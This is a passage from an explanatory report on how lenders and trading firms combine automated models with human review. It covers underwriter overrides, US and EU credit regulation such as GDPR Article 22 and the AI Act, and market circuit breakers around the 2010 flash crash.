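People may still catch some errors without special preparation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could use other information about the family, unlike an official who sees only the score.

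Experiments in finance also suggest that human override does not always fail. Evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study made better overrides when they saw the algorithm's reasons. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice that a human banker helped produce at a large European savings bank. The results contradicted the concern that bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

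These examples count against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they also support Green's demand for evidence. Results vary so much among judges, loan officers and bankers that a lender cannot assume its own underwriters will improve decisions. It has to test them on the cases it plans to refer.

Another reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. An applicant may want to explain a missed payment or point out that a record belongs to someone else. An underwriter can correct the record without being better than a model at predicting defaults. But this works only if the underwriter can speak to the applicant and change the data, so a rule that only requires someone to approve the decision is not enough.

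### Why refusals are hard to grade

Testing underwriters is difficult because the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label, and those cases are rarely typical of the rest. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose the models recommend approving 600 referred applications and refusing 400. Underwriters change 100 of the approvals to refusals and 50 of the refusals to approvals. Two years later, the lender can check how the 50 additional loans performed, but it cannot tell whether the 100 applicants refused by override would have repaid, so it can evaluate only a third of the overrides.

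The missing outcomes could reverse the lender's conclusion. If 20 of those 100 people would have defaulted, the refusals avoided £100,000 in losses and gave up £40,000 in profit, a net gain of £60,000. If only six would have defaulted, the refusals produced a net loss of £17,000. The lender's records would be identical in both cases. The lender can't assume that these people would have repaid as often as those whose approvals the underwriters confirmed, because the underwriters had reasons, good or bad, for refusing them.

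Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in a 2018 study of bail decisions. Some judges release more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was therefore known. They then checked whether an algorithm would have been better than stricter judges at choosing which of these defendants to detain.

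The lender can use the same idea if it assigns referred applications to underwriters at random. Suppose two underwriters each receive 1,000 applications. One approves 800, of which 48 default, and the other approves 700, of which 35 default. If the stricter underwriter refuses everyone the lenient one would, plus another 100 people, about 13 of those 100 would have defaulted. Refusing them avoids £65,000 in default losses and gives up £43,500 in profit, so it is worthwhile.

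That calculation fails if the two underwriters refuse different kinds of people. For example, the stricter one might be generous to the self-employed and harsh on seasonal workers, and the lender could then learn little about either group from the 13 defaults. Comparing the underwriters within each kind of application reduces the problem but leaves fewer cases in each comparison.

The lender could get direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants whom underwriters want to refuse. At a default rate of 20%, each such loan would cost the lender £600 on average, or £60,000 for 100 loans. The lender could limit the cost by offering smaller loans, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. It could also check credit-bureau records to see how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those records leave out anyone whom every lender refused.

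Breast screening can reveal some of the arbitration panel's wrong dismissals, because a cancer the panel dismissed may appear before the next screening round. Lenders have no similar check on refusals, since someone who never receives a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. A lender that grades underwriters only on known outcomes will therefore miss their bad refusals, which gives underwriters who understand this a reason to refuse doubtful applicants. Similarly, a judge may expect more criticism for releasing someone who offends again than for detaining someone who would not have.

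## Credit decisions: referral, override and the law

Even if a lender cannot learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, it can record who overrode its models, in which direction and why. US bank regulators asked for such records for decades. European law instead gives applicants who are refused automatically the right to have a person review the decision.

### One application, two scores

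Suppose a self-employed courier asks the hypothetical lender for £8,000 to repair a roof. The credit-bureau model puts the probability of default at 6%. The bank-transaction model puts it at 14%, because payments from the courier's main customer stopped two months ago. The lender approves loans below 9.1%, as in the earlier example, so it would approve this one based on the first estimate and refuse it based on the second.

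The system also applies policy rules, which are fixed conditions such as a minimum age or a limit on repayments relative to income. An application that breaks a rule fails whatever its scores. The courier's application breaks none, so the outcome depends on how the lender combines the two estimates. For 10,000 applications that satisfy the policy rules, the results might look like this:

| | Bank-transaction model passes | Bank-transaction model fails |
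|---|---|---|
| **Credit-bureau model passes** | Approve: 6,500 | Refer: 300 |
| **Credit-bureau model fails** | Refer: 200 | Refuse: 3,000 |

The courier is one of the 300 in the top right cell, and an underwriter will decide.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US federal bank regulator, described this arrangement in a 2007 manual for its examiners. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* calls it a dual-scoring matrix and the two cells where the scores conflict a "gray area". It says the bank should use data to resolve these conflicts, by tracking past losses for each combination of scores and adjusting its cut-offs so that the system approves the better combinations and rejects the worse ones. It does not say that a person should decide the conflicting cases.

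Suppose underwriters approve 200 of the 300 applicants who pass only the bureau model, and 30 of them default. They approve 100 of the 200 who pass only the bank-transaction model, and five default. Given these default rates of 15% and 5%, the lender might decide to refuse the first group automatically, but it would be premature to approve the second group automatically and close the queue. With only 100 loans, the second group's true default rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, a range that includes the 9.1% line. The underwriters also chose those 100 applicants, and the 100 they refused may be worse risks.

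Two scores can also conflict because they predict different events or cover different periods. The FDIC explains that FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. If an applicant has a 6% chance of default in the first year and an 11% chance over two years, a one-year model and a two-year model can both be right yet give estimates on opposite sides of a lender's 8% cutoff. The lender should check that its models predict the same event over the same period before it treats a conflict as a warning.

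In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, gave the more extreme example of a card issuer that combines a credit score with a score for how likely the customer is to carry a balance and pay interest. A customer who scores high on credit and low on carrying a balance is safe but unprofitable, so a reviewer has nothing to resolve. The OCC also warned that two models that work well separately may give different results together, and told banks to monitor the combinations of scores.

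### Fannie Mae's "Refer with Caution"

Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, publishes one of the most detailed referral procedures. A lender enters an application into Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter, to find out whether the company would accept the loan. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019), the result "Refer with Caution" means that the application's combined risk factors exceed what the company accepts for loans approved through the software, so the result does not indicate that the software's answer is uncertain.

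The lender should then take these steps:

1. Check that the application records all the borrower's income, assets and debts correctly, add anything important that is missing, and resubmit it.
2. Check the credit report for errors and contradictions.
3. Look for relevant information outside the submitted data, including any unusual circumstances behind serious credit problems.
4. If the software still returns "Refer with Caution", decide whether to underwrite the loan by hand under Fannie Mae's separate manual rules, where the type of loan allows it.

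*Fannie Mae Guidelines* reproduces a 2023 version of the text that has the same steps in a slightly different order. In both versions, the search for a fault comes before any judgement about the borrower. Lecky similarly checked the papers in the chronometer boxes before blaming the clocks.

The last step is optional, and a lender that takes it must do more work. It also loses some protection. Fannie Mae normally requires lenders to guarantee that a loan meets its rules, and can make them buy back one that does not. It partly waives those guarantees for loans the software approves, but not for "Refer with Caution" loans. A busy lender therefore has good reasons to treat the referral as a refusal.

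Desktop Underwriter can also return "Out of Scope", meaning it cannot assess that kind of loan, property or borrower. This is an abstention, and the lender has to underwrite the loan by hand to go ahead. If a lender sent both this result and a finding of too much risk to one queue marked "referred", its underwriters could not tell whether the software had judged the loan too risky or had been unable to assess it.

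### When a person must recheck an acceptance

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on mortgages. HUD built a statistical scorecard called TOTAL for these loans. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* describes two results. "Accept" means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions, and "Refer" means an underwriter must assess it. A lender may not approve or deny a loan based on the scorecard's result alone.

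The exceptions matter more here, because they send loans back to a person after the scorecard has accepted them. According to HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015), the lender must downgrade an "Accept" and underwrite the loan by hand if, among other things:

- the file contains information that the scorecard cannot evaluate, or other information it did not consider that affects whether the FHA can insure the loan;
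- the borrower disputes accounts with bad payment records that total $1,000 or more;
- the borrower came out of bankruptcy less than two years ago, or lost a home through foreclosure less than three years ago;
- the borrower has certain undisclosed mortgage debts;
- the borrower's business income has fallen by more than 20%.

Several of these triggers are disagreements in the sense used here, but between records rather than models. When a borrower disputes an account, the borrower and the credit bureau disagree about the debt. When a mortgage is undisclosed, the application conflicts with another record. In both cases the scorecard may have calculated correctly from questionable data, and the underwriter can use the conflict to identify which data to check.

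HUD also set tolerances for differences between the figures a lender first entered and those it later verified. The lender need not run the scorecard again if verified income is no more than 5% below the original figure, or if verified cash reserves are no more than 10% below. These limits apply only to shortfalls, because income above the original figure would not make the loan riskier.

A lender that corrects an error in a Fannie Mae application can resubmit it, but once an FHA loan needs a downgrade, the lender must stop using the automated system for that loan. The FHA rule prevents a loan officer from adjusting the entries until the scorecard accepts the loan again, and it means the underwriter's decision replaces the scorecard's result.

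Sometimes the scorecard conflicts with a rule. A loan can receive "Accept/Ineligible", meaning the borrower's credit is good enough but the mortgage breaks an FHA requirement. The loan's report lists the requirement, so the lender knows what to correct. When two scores conflict, an underwriter has no such guidance unless the system shows why they differ.

The history of another FHA rule suggests that mandatory review can limit higher-risk lending. In a letter to lenders, HUD (2013) added a downgrade for every loan with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. It removed the equivalent rule from the scorecard in August 2016. HUD (2019) reported that the removal had contributed to a significant increase in the higher-risk loans it insured, and updated the scorecard again.

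If underwriters had approved nearly all of the loans that the rule sent them, removing it would have changed little. Either underwriters refused many of the loans, or lenders dropped the applications to avoid the work. HUD's statement does not show which happened. If underwriters refused the loans, people made a decision about each borrower, but if lenders dropped the applications, the rule was in effect an automatic refusal that no one recorded as a refusal.

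### How lenders count overrides

Lenders divide overrides by direction. A high-side override refuses an applicant whose score is above the cut-off, and a low-side override approves one whose score is below it. The OCC recommended these definitions:

- **High-side override rate**: refusals above the cut-off, divided by all applicants above the cut-off.
- **Low-side override rate**: approvals below the cut-off, divided by all applicants below the cut-off.

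Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off, and send applicants who score within it to an analyst. In the OCC's example the band runs from 190 to 210. Banks commonly left these applicants out of their override figures, which the OCC considered inappropriate. It wanted banks to use the upper limit, 210, as the cut-off when calculating overrides.

The choice of method can change the low-side override rate a great deal. Suppose 6,000 applicants score above 210, 1,000 fall in the band and 3,000 score below 190. Underwriters refuse 300 of the first group and approve 400 of the second and 60 of the third. The high-side rate is 300 out of 6,000, or 5%, under either method. If the bank leaves out the band, its low-side rate is 60 out of 3,000, or 2%. Under the OCC's method, which includes it, the rate is 460 out of 4,000, or 11.5%.

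The OCC's method counts every approval in the band as an override but no refusals, although the system recommended neither. The two-score matrix raises the same problem. If an application must pass both models to meet the cut-off, all 300 approvals among the lender's 500 disputed applications are low-side overrides. If the lender leaves the disputed cells out of the count, none of them are. The lender would learn more by reporting the disputed cells separately, with the share that each underwriter approves and how those loans perform.

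The OCC also sorted overrides by reason:

| Type | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management has a special rule for this kind of application | The bank refuses all loans for a type of property it no longer finances |
| Informational | The underwriter knows something the model does not use | The applicant keeps large deposits at the bank |
| Intuitive | The underwriter has a "gut feeling" | The applicant seemed evasive on the telephone |

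The experiments described earlier suggest that overrides help most when the person has information the models lack, which favours informational overrides. The bank must record the underwriter's reason at the time of the decision, because someone asked for a reason months later can easily present a gut feeling as information.

### What a high override rate can mean

Neither the OCC nor the FDIC set a maximum override rate. The OCC told banks to adopt their own limits, and noted that vendors' manuals usually included a suggested limit. A reasonable rate depends on the product, on whether the model makes the decision or only informs it, and on how recently the bank introduced the model. Underwriters often override a new system more until they trust it.

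A persistently high override rate may mean that the model leaves out something important. If 40 of the lender's 60 approvals below a score of 190 cite large deposits, the lender should probably add deposits to the model rather than rely on underwriters to notice them. A high rate may also mean that underwriters are ignoring a good model. The FDIC warned that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score.

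Overrides also make it harder to tell whether the model works. Suppose applicants who score just below the cut-off of 190 would default 20% of the time on average. Underwriters approve 60 of them who have unusually good collateral, and three (5%) default. If the lender's report does not mark these loans as overrides, applicants below the cut-off will seem safe and the cut-off will seem too strict. Lowering it would let in ordinary applicants, who default four times as often.

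Override records can also reveal unequal treatment. Suppose 500 members of each of two ethnic groups score just below the cut-off, and underwriters approve 50 members of one group and 20 of the other. The combined low-side rate of 7% might be within the bank's limit, but the rates for the two groups are 10% and 4%. The scores cannot explain this gap, because all 1,000 people have similar ones.

The OCC told its examiners to make this kind of comparison. They could take applicants from one group whom underwriters had approved below the cut-off, find applicants from a legally protected group with similar scores whom the bank had refused, and check whether the refused applicants were equally well qualified. There may be an innocent explanation for the difference, such as better collateral, but the bank has to be able to produce it.

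The OCC reasoned that if a bank relies only on scores, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so different outcomes are not unequal treatment in this sense. Overrides make unequal treatment possible, as does uneven help before scoring, for example if a loan officer tells some applicants but not others how to correct their credit records. Fannie Mae's instruction to check and resubmit the data is sensible, but it depends on staff making the same effort for everyone. Removing people from the process does not guarantee fair decisions either, because scores can still disadvantage a group through the variables they use.

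### Who bears the delay

Some groups may go to review more often, even if reviewers treat everyone alike. Models tend to disagree about people with short or unusual records, such as recent immigrants and young people. The FHA's rule on falling business income affects self-employed people. Its rule on disputed accounts affects people who challenge their credit reports, including those whose challenges are correct.

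Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and eventually approves the same share of those who stay in the process. It refers 5% of one group and 20% of the other, and one in ten referred applicants gives up or loses the house while waiting. Five applicants drop out of the first group and 20 out of the second. The lender records them as withdrawn, so its approval and override rates will not show the difference.

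The lender has to compare referral rates, waiting times and withdrawals between groups to find the difference. US mortgage lenders collect data on race and sex. For most other consumer credit, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask for this data, so they have to estimate group membership from information such as surnames and addresses. These estimates are much less reliable for any individual.

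A higher referral rate is not always a disadvantage. Review delays the decision, but it gives the courier a chance of approval if the system would otherwise have refused the application automatically. If the system would have approved it, review adds only the delay and a risk of refusal. The lender should therefore separate the two kinds of referral when it compares groups.

### US guidance before and after April 2026

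For 15 years, the main US text on overrides was SR 11-7, the model risk management guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. It treated overrides as evidence that a model had limitations or was not performing as intended. Banks were to analyse the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, suggested that the model needed revision.

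SR 11-7 also covered disagreement between models, though not over single applicants. It advised banks to compare a model's results with those of an alternative model or data source, a practice called benchmarking, and to investigate the differences. The FDIC's 2007 manual had given its examiners similar advice, adding that a difference does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, since the other model may use different data or methods. A bank could follow this advice by comparing results on thousands of old loans once a year, without ever sending a disputed application to an underwriter.

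On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides, which banks were expected to track under SR 11-7. It still covers monitoring, comparison of predictions with results, and "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output. A bank could track overrides under any of these headings.

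The new text is also weaker, since it sets no enforceable standards and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management, so the change does not protect a bank whose overrides amount to discrimination.

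The same day, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring guidance, including its definitions of high-side and low-side overrides and its advice on score bands. Banks may well keep using those definitions, because their reports and software already contain them. The OCC's list of rescinded documents does not include its credit card lending handbook, which the 1997 guidance cited for descriptions of override reports.

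SR 26-2 advises banks to consider risk across all their models together, including their reliance on common data, assumptions and methods, which could affect several models at once. This is the problem of common-cause failure. A bank following this advice would ask whether its second credit model could detect the first one's mistakes.

The scope of the guidance divides a system like the lender's into parts:

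- The two statistical models are within it.
- The rule that compares their results is probably outside it, because the definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank that chose its threshold by statistical analysis might have to count the rule as part of a model.
- A language model that reads applicants' letters is outside it, because the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence.

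The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including these excluded kinds. They do not seem to have issued it by late November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about how it examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

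The OCC has partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises. On 4 November, it issued a framework (OCC, 2026) for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and has a component on "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" controls. These terms usually mean that a person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can intervene.

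*OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says examiners may consider how serious and how reversible a decision is, and may look more closely at real-time credit decisions. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider human approval for consequential decisions and keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank can decide for itself which credit decisions need human involvement.

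Examiners were already asking about this before the framework came out. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of 13 October carried by Khaleej Times, cites unnamed sources who say US regulators want to know whether people remain involved in key decisions and how banks would shut down autonomous systems. The questions mainly concerned AI agents in areas such as cybersecurity, and the three agencies declined to comment.

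### The duty to give reasons

Unlike this guidance, Regulation B is binding. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A statement that the applicant did not reach the required score is not specific enough, so a statement that the lender's models disagreed would presumably not be enough either.

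The official commentary on Regulation B sets out which reasons for refusing credit a lender must give when it combines scoring with human judgement. If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an underwriter then refuses, the reasons must come from the underwriter's assessment. If the applicant falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the underwriter then refuses, the reasons must come from both.

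The courier's case resembles those in the grey band. If the underwriter refuses the loan, the lender should be ready to state what lowered the bank-transaction score, such as the missing payments, and what the underwriter found on review. The lender therefore has to save the main factors behind each model's estimate along with the underwriter's notes. An override based on gut feeling is hard to defend under this rule because the lender has no specific reason to give.

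Regulation B does not require anyone to review an automated refusal, and its deadline does little to shorten referral queues. The backlog in the earlier example delayed some applicants by about 11 hours, which is long enough for a buyer to lose a house, but the lender would still have had more than four weeks to meet the deadline.

### Automated refusals under EU law

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the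 applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless a person is meaningfully involved and has the authority and competence to change it. Merely having an employee confirm each result does not meet this requirement.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

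The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, applicants would have had no effective protection, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the bureau did not have to explain it.

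US regulators treated a high override rate as a warning sign, but under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, a rate close to zero may also be a problem. If a lender's underwriters refuse 99% of applicants with a poor bureau score, the score largely determines the outcome, however accurate it is. The court did not set a percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong.

For the lender with two models, Article 22 applies most clearly to the 3,000 applications that both models fail, because the system refuses them with no one involved. The 500 disputed applications are different because underwriters decide them, unless in practice they always follow one of the two scores. If they almost always follow the bureau score, a court could conclude that the bureau has decided these cases too.

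In February 2025, the same court ruled in a case involving the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet in Austria that people can require an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the system actually applied to their data. A bare algorithm or formula is not enough. This resembles Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons, but companies must explain the method as well as the main factors.

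### A right to ask for a person

Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new consumer credit law, avoids the argument over "solely". Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which have their own directive. Whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes the right to:

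- receive a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing;
- express a view to the lender;
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

This right applies even if an underwriter has already taken part, so the courier could use it after a referral that ended in refusal. The lender would be wise to give the review to someone else, because the first underwriter has already formed an opinion.

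The directive does not guarantee a different outcome or require the reviewer to predict default better than the models. Its value depends on whether the applicant has something new to tell the lender. The courier, for example, could explain that the main customer has changed banks and now pays into another account. An applicant who only hopes for a more generous opinion may gain little.

Review on request also corrects mistakes only for applicants who ask. If a lender wrongly refuses 100 people and ten of them request a review, at least 90 mistakes remain. People who understand the notice, write confidently and have time to pursue a review are probably more likely to ask, so this route may help them more than others with equally good cases.

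### The AI Act's oversight and backup provisions

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state.

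That last requirement suits a machine better than a loan decision, because switching off a scoring service does not protect applicants with deadlines. The lender would need to plan for them in advance, for example by keeping enough underwriters to handle urgent cases by hand.

Article 15(4) comes closest to the engineering methods described earlier. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because redundancy is optional, a lender with a single well-tested model could comply without adding a second.

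The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no similar requirement for credit decisions.

These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, EU applicants have to rely on the GDPR and the rules under the consumer credit directive.

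### No rule makes disagreement a trigger

The US and EU rules bring in a person, or impose a duty on the lender, for a variety of reasons:

| Rule | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae's procedure | The software finds too much risk | The lender checks the data and may underwrite by hand |
| FHA handbook | The scorecard returns "Refer", or listed facts undermine an "Accept" | An underwriter must assess the loan |
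| Regulation B | The lender refuses credit | The lender gives specific reasons |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has significant effects | The applicant can usually obtain human intervention |
| Directive 2023/2225 | The applicant asks, after an assessment that involved automated processing | The lender explains and reviews the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system is in use, from December 2027 | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs or stop the system |

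None of these rules requires a lender to send an application to a person because two models disagree on it. A lender that runs two models may average their estimates, follow the stricter one, or ignore the second whenever it conflicts with the first, as long as it meets its other duties. The FHA's list comes closest to such a requirement, but its triggers are conflicts between the scorecard's result and the facts in the file.

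A legal duty to review disagreements would apply only to lenders with more than one model, and they could avoid it by dropping the second model or choosing one that makes the same mistakes as the first. The law would then encourage lenders to choose second models that offer the least protection. The evidence that underwriters do better on such cases is also too limited to support a general requirement. However, the lender pays for the review while the applicant bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal, so without such a duty, lenders will probably review fewer cases than applicants would want.

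A right to request review can also catch errors that comparing models cannot. In an earlier example, a stranger's default lowered both scores because both models used the same bureau file. The system would refuse this loan automatically, but the applicant knows that the default belongs to someone else. In the EU, the applicant can request human review and point out the error. In the US, the lender must tell the applicant that a past default was a main reason for the refusal and name the bureau that supplied the record. The applicant can then dispute the record with the bureau and apply again.

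## Trading and payments: automatic stops and human release

Securities regulators go further than the credit rules in the previous section and require trading firms to block certain orders automatically, whatever the trader or algorithm intended, mainly because losses can grow so quickly. In August 2012, about 45 minutes of trading through a faulty order router cost the US broker Knight Capital over $460 million. The automatic stop has to come before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and the person's main task is to decide when trading can restart.

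### From the order screen to the exchange

A trading firm's software checks each order before sending it to an exchange. It compares the order's price with recent prices, and its size and value with preset limits. If an order fails a check, the software applies either a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, which shows a warning that the trader can override.

As a backup to these checks, a firm can pause its own quoting. A firm that quotes prices automatically usually takes market data from several sources and keeps its own count of what it has bought and sold. If two price feeds differ, a feed stops updating, or the firm's count does not match the exchange's record of its trades, the software can withdraw the firm's quotes until someone finds out why. Knight had no test for out-of-date data, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter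 of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise to generate quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million.

A kill switch cancels orders waiting at exchanges but cannot undo completed trades, so using it may leave a firm exposed. Suppose a bank buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell index futures of the same value, so that it gains or loses little if the market moves. If someone uses the kill switch between the two trades, the bank holds the shares without protection, and a 2% fall in their price costs it £200,000.

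The exchange controls the last layer and can halt trading in one security or in the whole market. A halt applies to every firm, including those whose systems are working properly.

### What the US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

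- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker itself;
- block orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule sets no figures for the thresholds and does not mention a kill switch.

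The EU's technical standard for firms that use trading algorithms, known as RTS 6, is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it is connected to. It sets separate duties for checks before an order, alerts during trading and controls afterwards because, the Commission reasoned, different risks need different controls. The alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. After trading, the firm must compare its own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others.

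RTS 6 also regulates human release. A firm must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, the system disables it until a designated staff member turns it back on. A firm may override its own checks and send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who placed the order cannot release it alone.

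Exchanges have their own duties. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a handbook copy of the corresponding standard for trading venues, lists limits on how many orders each member can send per second, mechanisms to manage volatility, and pre-trade checks.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

When a firm pauses its own trading, it protects itself but also removes a buyer or seller from the market. On 6 May 2010, so many firms paused at once that some US shares briefly had almost no buyers. The main account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator.

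The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund started to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. At 2:45:28, with few buyers left, the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

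The worst disruption in individual shares came later. Many firms that normally quoted prices for these shares had software that paused when prices moved too far too quickly, because such a move could mean the data was wrong. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the firm was still within its risk limits, and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades, which could leave the firm with only one side of a hedge. Some firms resumed with worse prices or smaller quantities, and others withdrew completely. Brokers that usually filled small investors' orders in-house sent those orders to the exchanges instead, where they competed for the few remaining buyers.

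Some of these orders reached stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that firms posted far from the market only to meet a duty to quote. Shares traded for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

Each firm had sensible reasons to pause. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares near the current price, and an order to sell 6,000 arrives. If one firm has paused, the other nine can still absorb the order. If seven have paused, only 3,000 shares sell near the current price and the rest sell for whatever anyone will pay. The resulting price fall may then trigger the remaining firms' pauses. A sharp fall reaches all ten firms at once, so it is a common cause that can trigger their separate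 fail-safes together and leave the market with too few buyers.

The CFTC and SEC staff found that doubt about market data affected what firms did during the crash, though they did not consider delayed data the primary cause. Because the price falls were largely real, checks meant to catch bad data were often reacting to genuine prices. Forbidding firms to pause would still be a poor remedy, because a firm that keeps quoting on wrong data can lose its capital.

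Unlike the firms' own pauses, the five-second pause in the E-mini stopped sellers as well as buyers, which gave buyers time to return before selling resumed. One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it supports letting an exchange that can see everyone's orders decide when to halt trading.

### Price bands and the halts of 24 August 2015

From June 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they started to replace these pauses with price bands, which prevent extreme trades. For most of the day, a large company's share can trade only within 5% of its average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $40, no one can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the lowest price at which anyone will sell falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses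 trading for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

Separate limits apply to the whole market. The old limits started at a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so they were not triggered on the day of the flash crash, when the index fell by just over 9%. The present limits halt all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or by 13%, unless it is late in the day, and close the market after a 20% fall. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% during the flash crash, so the present limits would have halted trading. They did halt it on four days in March 2020.

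US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, according to a research note that SEC staff published that December. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds and similar products.

An exchange-traded fund holds many shares, and firms that quote a price for the fund calculate it from the prices of those shares. That morning, many shares had not started trading and others were paused, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth. They quoted cautiously or stopped quoting. The prices of some funds then fell much further than those of the shares they held.

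The bands could also delay the recovery. Suppose a fund holding $40 worth of shares has traded at an average of $30 for five minutes. Under the 10% band that then applied early in the morning, its price could rise only to $33 before buyers hit the limit and triggered another pause. Exchanges had moved the decision to halt from the firm to the market, but they still made it one security at a time, even though a fund's value depends on hundreds of others. They later changed how trading resumes, so that if buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price within a set range, the pause continues and the range widens.

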